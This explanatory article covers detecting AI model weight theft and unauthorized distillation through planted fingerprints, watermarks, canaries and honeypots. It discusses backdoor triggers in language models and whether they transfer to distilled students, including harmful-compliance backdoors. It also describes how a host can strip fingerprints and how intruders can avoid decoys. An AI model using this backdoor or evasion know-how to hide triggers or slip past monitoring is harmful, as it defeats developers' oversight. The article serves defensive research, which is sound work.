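# Traps, canaries and fingerprints for detecting model theft and unauthorized distillation

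## Two ways to copy a model and the marks that can expose it

An AI model such as a chatbot is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, and they hold nearly everything the model can do. Developing a leading commercial model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and copying one costs far less. A copier can take the file itself, which is weight theft (security writers say exfiltration), or collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is distillation. Developers and academic researchers have devised several kinds of marks and traps to detect copying, but few work equally well against both methods, because a stolen file and an imitation retain different features of the original.

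### What the copier gets

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses its weights to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it uses those probabilities to pick the next token. Anyone who has the weights can run this calculation on their own machines. The research organization RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in computer memory, points out that a competitor can run a stolen model, or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples), at almost no extra cost.

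For this reason, many developers keep the file on servers they control and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, under a license that may set conditions. According to the safety report, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, but leaks have happened. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The French developer Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model that an employee of a business partner had made public (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*).

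Distillation needs no access to the file. Suppose a company wants a small model that solves arithmetic problems. Through the API, it asks a large model what twelve pens cost if three cost $2. The large model replies that twelve pens make four groups of three, and that at $2 per group the total is $8. The company stores the question and answer, does the same for fifty thousand other questions, and trains its small model to give each stored answer a high probability, token by token. Each training step shifts the small model's weights slightly, until it tends to break up such problems in the same way. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. The steps before the final "$8" are a reasoning trace, which is more useful as training data than the result alone because it gives the student a method to imitate.

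Most distillation is ordinary engineering. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) notes that it is a common way to obtain a model that is cheap to run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" even in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it accuses three Chinese competitors of copying its Claude models. Unauthorized distillation uses the same training procedure, but without permission from the teacher model's owner and usually in violation of the owner's terms of service.

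### What passes to a student

A stolen file contains everything the model learned, including responses no customer has ever seen, whereas a student can learn only from what its teacher's answers reveal. To measure the difference, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained two teachers to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused 99% and 100% of the triggered requests. The researchers then trained four students on the teachers' written answers to everyday prompts, which included no triggered refusals. The students refused between 0% and 3% of triggered requests, about the same as before training.

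But when the students were trained on the same kind of prompts and also learned from the teachers' probabilities for every possible next token, they refused between 19% and 85.5% of triggered requests. A trigger changes a teacher's choice of words only when it is present, so ordinary answers contain almost no trace of it. The full probabilities seem to contain more. Someone who copies a model through an API typically receives text, or text with a few of the probabilities, so the low figures from training on text alone are the better guide to what a developer should expect.

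A better trigger may not make the method work. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing triggers do not reliably pass to students, and introduced a design that does when students are trained to match their teacher's probabilities. The new trigger combines several common words, each likely to appear in the student's training data. Mansurov and colleagues used this type of trigger for the figures above, and it still failed to pass to students trained on the teacher's text. A student can learn a trigger if its training data includes triggered prompts and their answers, but then the trigger is no longer hidden from the copier.

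Text can pass on things that no reader can see in it. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on the questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, and had them write only number sequences. Students trained on these sequences gained about three percentage points on the exam on average. Part of that gain came from the procedure itself. One student gained 3.5 points from the exam-trained teacher, but also gained 2.0 from a teacher that had never trained on the exam, a difference of three questions out of 198. The evidence is firmer on ARC-Challenge, an easier science exam, where the same student gained 6.3 points from the exam-trained teacher's numbers and lost 2.6 with the other teacher's.

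In related experiments on "subliminal learning", a teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats but writes only number sequences, and a student model trained on those sequences sometimes becomes fond of cats too. Researchers dispute how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties it to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

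Mansurov and colleagues suggest an explanation for both results. Training the teacher on an exam slightly shifts its probabilities at many points in its output, so any large sample of its text carries some of the shift. A secret tied to one rare input leaves the rest of the output unchanged. This means a developer's mark has a fair chance of reaching a student if it is a faint bias spread over all answers, but very little chance if it is a single hidden response.

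### The marks

A planted fingerprint is a secret question-and-answer pair that the developer trains into the model, such as an odd question that only this model answers with a certain invented name. The developer later puts the question to a suspected copy and checks the reply. A natural fingerprint is a feature that the model has without anyone planting it, such as a statistical pattern in its weights or a habit of phrasing. It is useful to the extent that the model's descendants keep it and unrelated models lack it. Research papers often call planted fingerprints "invasive" and natural ones "intrinsic", as Xu and colleagues do in their survey. Some older papers call a planted fingerprint a "model watermark".

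A watermark here is a statistical bias in word choice that readers cannot see. In the common design, a secret key and the last few tokens sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at every step, and the software makes the green ones somewhat more likely. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) builds on this design. A watermark is "radioactive" if a tester can detect it in a model trained on the watermarked text.

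A canary is unique invented content, such as a fictitious mineral with a made-up melting point, planted where a copier will collect it. A model that later gives that melting point very probably learned it from the planted text, directly or indirectly.

The remaining methods monitor the copier's activity and can work before any copy exists. A decoy is a fake file, credential, endpoint (a network address that accepts requests) or tool that no legitimate user has reason to touch, so any use of it is suspicious. A traffic pattern is a regularity across many API requests that suggests someone is harvesting answers. A single request for careful data analysis is not suspicious, but Anthropic reports seeing variations on such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts may belong to a proxy network (also called a transfer station), a reseller that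 reaches the model through many accounts and hides who is sending the requests.

The methods also differ in the access they require. A tester with black-box access sees only the suspect model's answers, sometimes with their probabilities. White-box access lets the tester inspect the model's weights and internal calculations. A rival that sells its model through an API normally gives outsiders black-box access at most.

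| Mark | Can it reveal weight theft? | Can it reveal distillation? | Access to the suspect model | When the developer must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fingerprint | Yes | Seldom, if the student learned from text alone | Black-box | Before the weights leave its control |
| Natural fingerprint | Yes | Sometimes, through similar answers | White-box for features of the weights; black-box for habits of answering | No preparation, but it needs the original model for comparison |
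| Canary | Only if the stolen model had itself learned the canary | Yes | Black-box | Before the copier collects the answers |
| Decoy | Yes, including failed attempts | Only if a student learns to call a fake tool | None for files, credentials and endpoints; black-box for fake tools | Before the intruder or copier arrives |
| Watermark | Seldom | Yes, if it is radioactive | Black-box or white-box | Before it sends out the answers |
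| Traffic pattern | No | It reveals the harvesting of answers, not the student | None; the developer's own logs suffice | Before the requests arrive |

Most watermarking happens in the software that draws each token, outside the weights, so a thief who runs the stolen weights with other software produces text without the watermark. The more common problem is that watermarks can expose copying only if the developer added them before deployment, as Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*. The same is true of every planted mark. A developer that planted none can still compare models for natural fingerprints and search whatever logs it kept.

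### Reading a test result

Suppose a developer tries out a watermark test on 100 models that it distilled from its own watermarked model and 100 that it knows have never trained on that model's answers. The test flags 80 of the distilled models, so its detection rate is 80%. It also flags one of the other 100, so its false-positive rate, the share of innocent models it flags, is 1%. The detection rate has several other names. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) list "effectiveness", "true positive rate" and "efficacy" in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* Some papers call it "reliability", which others use to mean the absence of false matches.

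A p-value describes the result for one suspect. It is the chance of a result at least this strong if the suspect were innocent. Say that half of all tokens are green by chance, and that the developer gives the suspect 1,000 different openings, records the next token after each, and finds that 550 are green. In their watermarking paper Xu and colleagues give a cautious formula for this case:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

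Here n is the number of tokens, g the share that are green and γ the share expected by chance. With n = 1,000, g = 0.55 and γ = 0.5, p is exp(−5), or about 0.007, so an innocent model would produce a green share this high at most about seven times in a thousand. With only 100 tokens, the same share gives p = 0.61, which is not evidence of copying.

If the developer flags every suspect with a p-value below 0.01, it will wrongly flag at most 1% of innocent models on average, or up to three in a search through 300. The probability that a suspect is a copy also depends on how likely copying was before the test, so a p-value of 0.007 does not mean there is a 99.3% chance that the suspect is a copy.

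### Relation, permission and identity

Tests on models mostly address whether a suspect model is related to the developer's own, not whether someone made it from that model without permission or who did so. Even a positive result can mislead, because two models may resemble each other through a common ancestor. Huang and colleagues found that fingerprinting methods designed for text can mistake two models that handle both images and text for the same model if they share an underlying language model, as Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B do. A secret planted in only one of them would avoid that confusion.

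A fingerprint test can show that one model was built from another, but not whether the developer had permission, which depends on contracts and licenses. In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without naming the model it was built on. Users noticed signs of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Cursor confirmed the connection; its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that the company was using Kimi under an "authorized commercial partnership", so an accusation of theft based on a fingerprint match would have been wrong.

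Llama3-V, released in 2024, was an uncredited derivative of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Anyone could download the original's weights, so Llama3-V's makers had no need to steal them. They withdrew the model after outsiders used black-box fingerprinting to expose the resemblance.

Identifying who took a model or its answers usually requires evidence from outside the model. Comparing miqu-1-70b with Mistral's models could have shown where it came from, but not that a partner's employee had released it. This can be harder with distillation. A canary in a student model shows that the planted text reached its training data, but the student's maker may have harvested the text, bought it from a reseller or found it on a web page where a customer had posted it. In February 2026, Anthropic named the laboratories it holds responsible for harvesting Claude's answers, based on network addresses, request metadata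 and, in some cases, what other companies had observed.

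## Planting a secret fingerprint in the weights

To plant a fingerprint, a developer briefly fine-tunes the model before anyone else receives the weights, until it reliably gives secret answers to secret triggers. A tester can later count how many of those answers a suspect model gives. Security researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor. Attackers plant backdoors to make a model misbehave, but fingerprinting uses the same mechanism harmlessly.

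### The procedure

The scheme in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), which many later papers use as a baseline, is a simple example. It has ten secret questions. Each is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten have the same answer, the Japanese word for hedgehog. Training then lowers a quantity called the loss:

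loss = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the question, y is the planted answer, and p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. If the model initially assigns "hedgehog" a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8. Once the probability reaches 99%, the loss is 0.01.

Training on gibberish alone would damage the model, so the recipe adds five ordinary instructions and answers for every planted pair, for a total of sixty training examples. Fingerprinting a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights takes less than a minute on one data-center graphics chip.

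Later schemes do more to preserve the model's other behavior. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) add a second term to the loss, which grows as the model's probabilities on ordinary questions drift from those of the original. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) average the new weights with the original ones after each training step, with the original contributing three quarters of the average.

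The developer runs standard benchmarks before and after planting the fingerprint to check that ordinary performance has not dropped. In the Chain & Hash tests, most scores changed by less than 2%. However, one Llama 3 model's score on school mathematics problems fell by 6.2% when the secret questions were natural ones. The same base model's score on an instruction-following test rose by 47% when the questions were gibberish, probably because fingerprint training had exposed it to many different prompts.

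If the results are acceptable, the developer releases the fingerprinted weights instead of the originals and keeps the questions and answers secret. The final step is to query a suspect model, which requires only black-box access. The tester can require the reply to begin with the planted answer or accept the answer anywhere in the reply. Strict matching produces fewer accidental matches, but it misses the fingerprint if the wording changes slightly.

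Testing also exposes the secret questions. Whoever runs the suspect model can log them, and anyone can see them if the developer publishes the result as proof. A host can then block them. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore advise developers to assume that a pair is worthless after one test, which is a good reason to plant many.

### Choosing questions and answers

Gibberish questions are easy to plant because they hardly overlap with anything else the model has learned. They are also easy to spot because they have high perplexity, a common measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a Llama 3 model to measure the perplexity of questions from several schemes. The Instructional Fingerprinting questions scored 1,048, natural questions from Chain & Hash scored 86, and KinGuard's own scored about 15.

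Natural questions are harder to spot among customers' requests, but the model already has likely answers to them. Training it to reply to an ordinary sentence about proteins with a sentence about Le Corbusier's architecture therefore greatly changes its probabilities. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 1,024 random answers to natural openings in Llama-3.1-8B and measured an average benchmark score of 55.8. Only 8.9% of the pairs survived later fine-tuning.

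Their alternative, Perinucleus sampling, picks answers that are unlikely but sensible. The model ranks every possible next token after the question by probability. The scheme skips the top tokens that together hold 80% of the probability, then picks one of the next three at random. In one pair, the opening says proteins play a vital role, and the planted continuation is "as enzymes in the body". With 1,024 such pairs, the model scored 61.1 on the benchmark, and 77% of the pairs survived the same fine-tuning.

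Chain & Hash can use either kind of question. Its answers come from a fixed list of 256 ordinary phrases, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". To select each answer, the developer runs the question and the whole question set through a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into an unpredictable number, and uses the last byte of the result to pick the phrase. Because the developer cannot choose the answers freely, ownership claims are harder to forge.

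MergePrint searches for a string that should still bring out the planted answer after someone merges the model with another, then trains the model to respond to that string with the answer. The strings it finds are gibberish. FPEdit edits selected layers of the network directly instead of using ordinary fine-tuning, so that a short phrase such as "ML CONFERENCE" produces "NeurIPS", the name of a machine-learning conference.

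Some recent designs use a trigger other than a single question. In *CTCC* (2025), the trigger is a contradiction between two messages in a conversation, such as when a user says they dislike drinking water and later mentions drinking three bottles of it. Because the model learns a rule, the developer can write new contradictions after the old ones become public.

KinGuard plants invented knowledge in a model. Xu, Tian and colleagues wrote more than 300 short texts about six members of two fictitious families and trained the model on them for 300 passes. To test a suspect model, they give it the first half of a text and measure how many words its continuation shares with the real second half.

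*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes knowledge instead of adding it. It takes 100 natural questions that the model answered confidently and trains the model to avoid its usual answers. A suspect model matches if it gives those answers almost no probability, or if its replies share almost no wording with them. However, a model might lack an answer for other reasons, such as being small or poorly trained. The paper reports almost no false matches on other models, and an unrelated Llama 3 model gave the usual answers an average probability of 38%, but a weaker model could come much closer to matching.

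| Scheme | Secret question | Expected reply | How it enters the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Gibberish plus "FINGERPRINT" | One word shared by all pairs | Fine-tuning |
| Chain & Hash | Natural or gibberish | One of 256 ordinary phrases, picked by a hash | Fine-tuning with varied system prompts |
| Perinucleus | Natural opening of a sentence | Sensible but unlikely continuation | Fine-tuning, with the weights pulled back toward the original |
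| MergePrint | Gibberish found by computer search | Fixed answer | Fine-tuning |
| FPEdit | Short phrase | Short related phrase | Direct editing of selected layers |
| CTCC | Two contradictory messages | Fixed answer | Fine-tuning of a small set of added weights |
| ForgetMark | Natural | Anything except the usual answer | Training to suppress the usual answers |
| KinGuard | First half of an invented text | Wording close to the second half | Further training on the invented texts |

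### How many pairs fit

Training a model to give random answers to natural questions began to reduce its ability significantly after 256 question-answer pairs. With Perinucleus, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs in one Llama-3.1-8B model without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. With ForgetMark, scores fell after far fewer questions, from an average of 0.640 with 25 questions to 0.631 with 100 and 0.593 with 200.

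A large supply of fingerprint pairs lets the developer keep testing after some pairs become public. It also lets the developer put a different set in each business partner's copy, so that it could trace a leaked model such as miqu-1-70b to the partner whose copy it was.

Three partners can try to defeat this by running their copies side by side and refusing any question on which the copies disagree. If every copy has its own pairs, the copies disagree on all the fingerprint questions, and the test finds nothing. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore assign each pair at random to about 24% of the copies. Out of 2,048 pairs, each copy receives about 500, and any three copies share about 29 (2,048 × 0.243³). The three copies agree on those 29, so comparing them reveals nothing. To identify a culprit, the developer gives every copy one point for each matching pair it contains and picks the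 copy with the highest score. In simulations with 2,048 copies, this found one of the three colluding copies almost every time. Larger groups require steeply more pairs, but they also need more computation because they must run every copy for every request.

### How often an innocent model matches

Suppose a developer draws ten answers at random from 256 options, and a suspect gives four of them. The chance that an innocent model gets exactly j of the ten right is

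P(j) = C(10, j) × (1/256)^j × (255/256)^(10−j)

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose which j questions match. For four matches, C(10, 4) is 210, and P(4) is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁸. Adding the chances of five to ten matches barely changes this, so an innocent model would get four or more right about 5 times in 100 million. Three or more would happen about 7 times in a million, and two or more about once in 1,500.

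Russinovich and colleagues accept two matches out of ten as proof. They assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental match per question, because a model can output any text, not just one of the 256 phrases. That gives a false-positive rate of 4.48 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 22,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is cautious for the models they measured. Before fingerprinting, those models' average probability of giving the planted answers ranged from about 5 in 10,000 down to 1 in 100 million.

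These calculations assume that the matches are independent, meaning that one match does not make another more likely. Drawing each answer separately at random ensures this, even if an unrelated model strongly favors certain replies. A model that starts every reply with "Sure" matches only where "Sure" was drawn. Matches on the Instructional Fingerprinting pairs are not independent, because the pairs share an answer. If an unrelated model happened to answer gibberish with the word for hedgehog, it would match all ten pairs, so ten matches are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

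Repeated attempts also invalidate the calculation. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so a tester may ask a question several times. After one round of fine-tuning, a Chain & Hash model needed 25 passes through its questions for a 99% chance of producing two correct answers. If an unrelated model has a one-in-1,000 chance of a match on each attempt, 25 passes give it about a 2.4% chance of two matches. With 270 passes, the most in the paper, that rises to about 72%. A tester should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and use the same number for unrelated models.

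For Perinucleus, where the planted answer is one of three plausible tokens, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues derive an upper limit on the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²)

M is the number of questions and m is the number of matches. This is the cautious watermark formula from the previous section in different notation, with a chance rate of one in three. Six matches out of ten give a limit of 0.24, which is no evidence of copying. Sixty out of 100 is the same share, but it lowers the limit to about 7 in 10 million. The true chance of a match is usually much lower than one in three, since the original model gave its planted answers an average probability of 1.4% before training.

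### Survival in ordinary use

Even honest hosts change how a model behaves, often by putting a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of every request. Russinovich and colleagues told fingerprinted models to talk like a pirate, to answer only questions about the weather, or to start every reply with "ANSWER:". With Instructional Fingerprinting, the probability of the planted answer fell below 4% when the instruction was merely to be courteous, and below 0.01% with some other instructions. With Perinucleus fingerprints, it fell below 10%.

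Training with a variety of system prompts helps a great deal. In Chain & Hash, it kept the average probability of the planted answers above 99% for gibberish questions and at 82.8% for natural ones. Perinucleus recovered to about 90% with a similar option, but this made the model less reliable at following system prompts in normal use. Random word choice also makes it harder to match answers, so *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares probabilities instead, using a natural fingerprint.

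Fine-tuning is harder for a fingerprint to survive, and the published results conflict. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* claims that fine-tuning erased none of its fingerprints. Xu, Tian and colleagues retested the scheme for KinGuard by fine-tuning marked models on three common instruction datasets. None of the planted answers survived on Llama 2 or Llama 3, while 12.5% to 87.5% survived on Qwen2.5, depending on the dataset. Chain & Hash did worse, with no planted answers surviving in eight of the nine tests and 10% surviving in the other.

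Yet Russinovich and colleagues report that Chain & Hash usually remains detectable after three passes of fine-tuning on complete datasets. Some of the disagreement may come from how detection is measured. Russinovich and colleagues repeat the questions until two answers match, whereas the retest reports the share of questions that produce the planted answer. If the probability of an answer drops to 5%, repeated sampling will find it, but a single attempt usually won't. The retests may also have used a simpler version of the scheme. *CTCC*, which shares authors with *KinGuard*, describes its Chain & Hash baseline as ten question-and-answer pairs and doesn't mention the varied prompts and random padding that Russinovich and colleagues credit for the scheme's durability. These retests also come from researchers presenting a rival scheme.

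The advantage of Perinucleus is that it can plant many pairs. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions, a model with 1,024 pairs kept 77% of them (about 790), and one with 8,192 kept over 60% (at least 4,900). In these two cases, planting more pairs lowered the share that survived but raised the total number.

KinGuard uses a different measure, the chance that a randomly chosen planted text scores higher than an ordinary control text. Guessing would give 50%. After fine-tuning, KinGuard's results ranged from 62% to 100%. The 62% was for Llama 2, and is only slightly better than the 55% for an unmarked Llama 2 model.

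ForgetMark fades with further training because the model starts giving the suppressed answers again. On a Mistral model, 82% to 87% of ForgetMark's questions still matched after 1,000 more steps, 55% to 61% after 5,000, and 18% to 23% after 20,000.

Merging, which combines the weights of two models, dilutes a fingerprint. In an equal mix with an unmarked relative, 61% to 74% of 1,024 Perinucleus pairs survived. When the marked model made up a fifth of the mix, at most 12% survived. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried several merging methods on Mistral. With one common method, an equal mix kept all of ForgetMark's matches, 87.5% of the Instructional Fingerprinting answers and none of Chain & Hash's.

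Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, does little harm to these fingerprints. In the *CTCC* tests on Llama 2 and Mistral, Instructional Fingerprinting and CTCC stayed at 100% with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and Chain & Hash stayed at 90% or above.

### A host that tries to hide the fingerprint

Nasery, Contente and colleagues studied a hypothetical host that wants to remove the fingerprint, which none of these changes aims to do. The host has the marked weights and knows how the scheme works, but does not know the secret pairs. It wants to keep selling useful answers and has no other model of equal quality. The researchers tested ten schemes on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

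At the best setting for each scheme, every fingerprint question failed for eight of the ten schemes, and 94% and 65% failed for the other two. The researchers also measured the host's loss of accuracy on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, science and trivia.

| Scheme | Fingerprint questions that failed | With looser matching | Approximate loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
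| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | 100% | 100% | 5% to 10% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 95% | Under 6% |
| FPEdit | 100% | About 90% | Up to 10% |
| MergePrint | 100% | Not applicable | None |
| RoFL | 100% | Not applicable | None |
| ProFLingo | 100% | Not applicable | None |
| EditMF | 94% | 70% to 95% when the tester also tries rewordings | Almost none |
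| Domain-specific watermark | 65% | Not applicable | 8% |

Four weaknesses explain the failures. The first is that most schemes look for an exact string, which a host can remove by changing the wording of its replies while keeping them useful. Accepting the string anywhere in the reply helps the developer, but more thorough rewording defeats that too. EditMF, which plants facts about characters in nonexistent novels, held up better because the tester can ask for the same fact in several ways.

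The host can disturb memorized answers with little loss of accuracy because the model gives them unusually high probabilities. The host can therefore recognize them and leave most other replies alone. Weaker training would make the answers less conspicuous, but fine-tuning erases low-probability answers first, so a pair trained strongly enough to survive fine-tuning tends to be strong enough for the host to notice. FPEdit's answers stand out less, so the host loses more accuracy by hiding them.

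Unnatural questions are the easiest weakness for the host of a stolen model to exploit. MergePrint, RoFL and ProFLingo use strings found by computer search, though RoFL and ProFLingo plant nothing because they look for quirks that a model already has. A small language model can tell such strings from real customers' messages almost perfectly, and the host loses nothing by refusing to answer them.

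The fourth weakness is statistical leakage. The domain-specific watermark trains a bias in word choice into the weights that is meant to appear only in answers on one subject, such as health. About 35% of texts on other subjects also carried the bias, which gave the host material to learn from. The watermark was still the most resistant of the ten schemes. The attack raised the median p-value for a single answer from about 10⁻¹¹ to about 0.05, but a tester could pool several answers to get stronger evidence.

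The failure rates count individual questions, so the developer can still have evidence of copying unless the rate is 100%. The 95% figure for Chain & Hash comes from a model with 128 pairs, of which about six would still match. If an unrelated model had a one in 1,000 chance of matching on each question, it would match on six or more about 5 times in a billion. Looser matching raises the chance of an accidental hit, but even at one in 100 per question, the chance of six or more matches would be about 0.2%. Russinovich and colleagues make a similar point about a different attack, in which GPT-4o reworded every reply from a marked model. Two of ten answers still matched, which met their threshold.

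Nasery, Contente and colleagues recommend that fingerprint questions look exactly like users' questions and that the answers not stand out in the model's probabilities. They also recommend that verification not depend on the model repeating a memorized string, and that the fingerprints be independent of each other so that a host cannot discover them by prompting the model.

ForgetMark and KinGuard, both from 2026, follow some of this advice. Both use natural-sounding questions, and neither relies on a short fixed answer. Both papers tested whether the fingerprint could be exposed by a standard probe, which gives the model a minimal prompt and checks the output for planted answers. The probe detected Instructional Fingerprinting every time and Chain & Hash half the time, but never KinGuard. Xu, Zhang and colleagues count ForgetMark as undetectable by design because it has no fixed answer.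 Neither paper reports a test against the attacks of Nasery, Contente and colleagues.

A host that disturbs memorized wording might lower KinGuard's score, which depends on shared wording with texts the model was trained on 300 times. Suppressing likely answers should not hide ForgetMark's fingerprint, because that fingerprint is the absence of those answers. A host would have to bring them back, and the fine-tuning results show that ordinary training already does so gradually.

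### Whether a distilled student inherits the fingerprint

Existing backdoors seldom pass to a distilled student. *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, a study from ETH Zurich, tested six backdoors that made Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests. With the trigger present, the teachers complied with 10% to 93% of the requests. The researchers then trained students on ordinary instructions, using the teachers' full probabilities as well as the text. The students complied with fewer than 6% of the triggered requests, and for half of the backdoors the trigger made no difference to the student.

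The triggers were deliberately rare, appearing in about 1% of the training instructions or in none. The study's own trigger, made of common words, succeeded up to about 60% of the time in students. But those students also learned from the teachers' full probabilities, which a copier seldom gets through an API.

*Inherited or Learned?*, from November 2026, tests what happens when the student's training data does include triggered prompts. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers to refuse any request containing the string "tq". They measured selectivity, the refusal rate with "tq" minus the average rate with six similar strings such as "zx". A model that reacts only to the real trigger scores 1, and one that treats all the strings alike scores 0. When the students' data contained no triggered prompts, their selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in all three families.

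With the trigger at the end of 5% of the prompts, the students' average selectivity rose to 0.51 for Qwen, 0.91 for Llama and 0.81 for Gemma. The researchers also trained students without a teacher, using the same prompts with human-written answers and adding the fixed refusal to the triggered ones. Llama students still reached 0.89 and Gemma students 0.77; only the Qwen students, which were the smallest, needed the teacher.

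A copier who collects answers through an API has no reason to send the developer's secret questions, so a planted fingerprint will rarely reveal distillation. The results without a teacher also suggest that publishing the pairs is risky. The Llama and Gemma students needed no more than 150 examples to learn the fingerprint, so other developers' models could learn it too if their training data included enough copies of a published question and its answer, even if those developers had never used the original model.

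The same study shows why a tester needs control questions. Qwen teachers that had learned to refuse requests ending in "tq" also refused 99% of the time after the other strings. A tester who tried only "tq" would have seen a perfect match and missed that almost any odd ending produced the same refusal.

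## Decoy files, credentials and endpoints against weight theft

Decoys, which security engineers call honeypots, can raise an alarm while an intruder is still inside the developer's network, possibly before any weights have left. This is earlier than a planted fingerprint can help, since a fingerprint is useful only after a stolen model turns up somewhere the developer can query it.

A decoy causes few false alarms because no legitimate user has a reason to touch it. Suppose staff and software open a developer's real weight files 10,000 times a day, and a monitoring program wrongly flags one access in a thousand as unusual. The security team then gets ten false alarms a day and may stop looking at them closely. Nothing should open a fake weight file except backup programs and virus scanners, which open every file they can reach. The developer has to exempt those programs from the alarm, so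 an intruder who takes over the backup program can read the decoy unnoticed.

A decoy that nobody has touched is only weak evidence that there is no intruder, because a thief who goes straight to the real weights never triggers it. Nor does it help against distillation, in which the copier never enters the network. (Fake tools placed in a model's answers are a separate kind of decoy for that purpose.)

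### Fake weight files

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights includes honeypots from level 3 upward of its five security levels. Its example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, with an alert if anyone opens the files. Most employees should not know which honeypots exist. Level 4 calls for better, heavily monitored honeypots. RAND adds that the practice is controversial and many experts consider it ineffective.

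Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on placement. Say a server holds 100 files, of which 10 are decoys, and an intruder opens 5 at random. The chance of at least one alarm is

P(alarm) = 1 − C(90, 5) / C(100, 5) ≈ 0.42

where C(90, 5) counts the choices of five files that include no decoy and C(100, 5) counts all choices of five. If the intruder opens 20 files, the chance rises to 90%.

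But few intruders choose files at random. If an intruder skips eight of the decoys because they have implausible sizes or old dates, only two decoys remain among 92 files, and the chance that opening five files triggers an alarm falls to 11%. The chance is zero if the intruder is an employee who knows exactly where the real weights are.

The developer can also exploit an intruder's interest in model weights. Suppose only 20 of the 100 files look like weights, and 10 of those are the decoys. An intruder who opens five of the 20 has a 98% chance of triggering an alarm. The decoys must be convincing, however, and RAND notes that some leading models already take up a terabyte or more, so a full-size decoy uses a lot of storage.

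### Fake model servers

A decoy can also imitate a server that runs a model. Several security companies have put such decoys on the open internet and published what they observed. Many of the decoys imitated Ollama, a program for running downloadable models, or LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to commercial models and stores the API keys for them.

GreyNoise's *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs* counts 91,403 attack sessions on fake Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two network addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days. Requests from these addresses tried the names of more than 73 models and contained harmless messages such as "hi", apparently to find out which models would respond. GreyNoise thinks the senders were looking for misconfigured gateways that would give them free access to commercial models.

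Zenity's *Scanning for AI* describes similar traffic between February and June 2026. Zenity's decoys received about 60,000 requests, from 235 addresses, that checked whether a server was working or which software version it ran. Clients at about 1,000 addresses read the decoys' lists of available models. One source tried 40 API keys on a fake LiteLLM gateway, including the default key "sk-1234".

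Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026, reports that some intruders installed cryptocurrency miners and searched for the gateway's master key. The key was not in any file on disk, so they read it from the running program's memory, which required detailed knowledge of LiteLLM.

Decoys normally raise few false alarms, but those on the open internet lose much of this advantage. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of another fake Ollama server, notes that research services such as Shodan and Censys routinely contact any server they can find. GreyNoise attributed one of the two campaigns it observed to researchers or bug hunters, although that campaign tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers. Zenity acknowledged that researchers use the same probing methods, but judged the traffic it saw malicious because of its volume and because threat databases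 had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. A decoy deep inside a company's network avoids most of this ambiguity because outside scanners cannot reach it.

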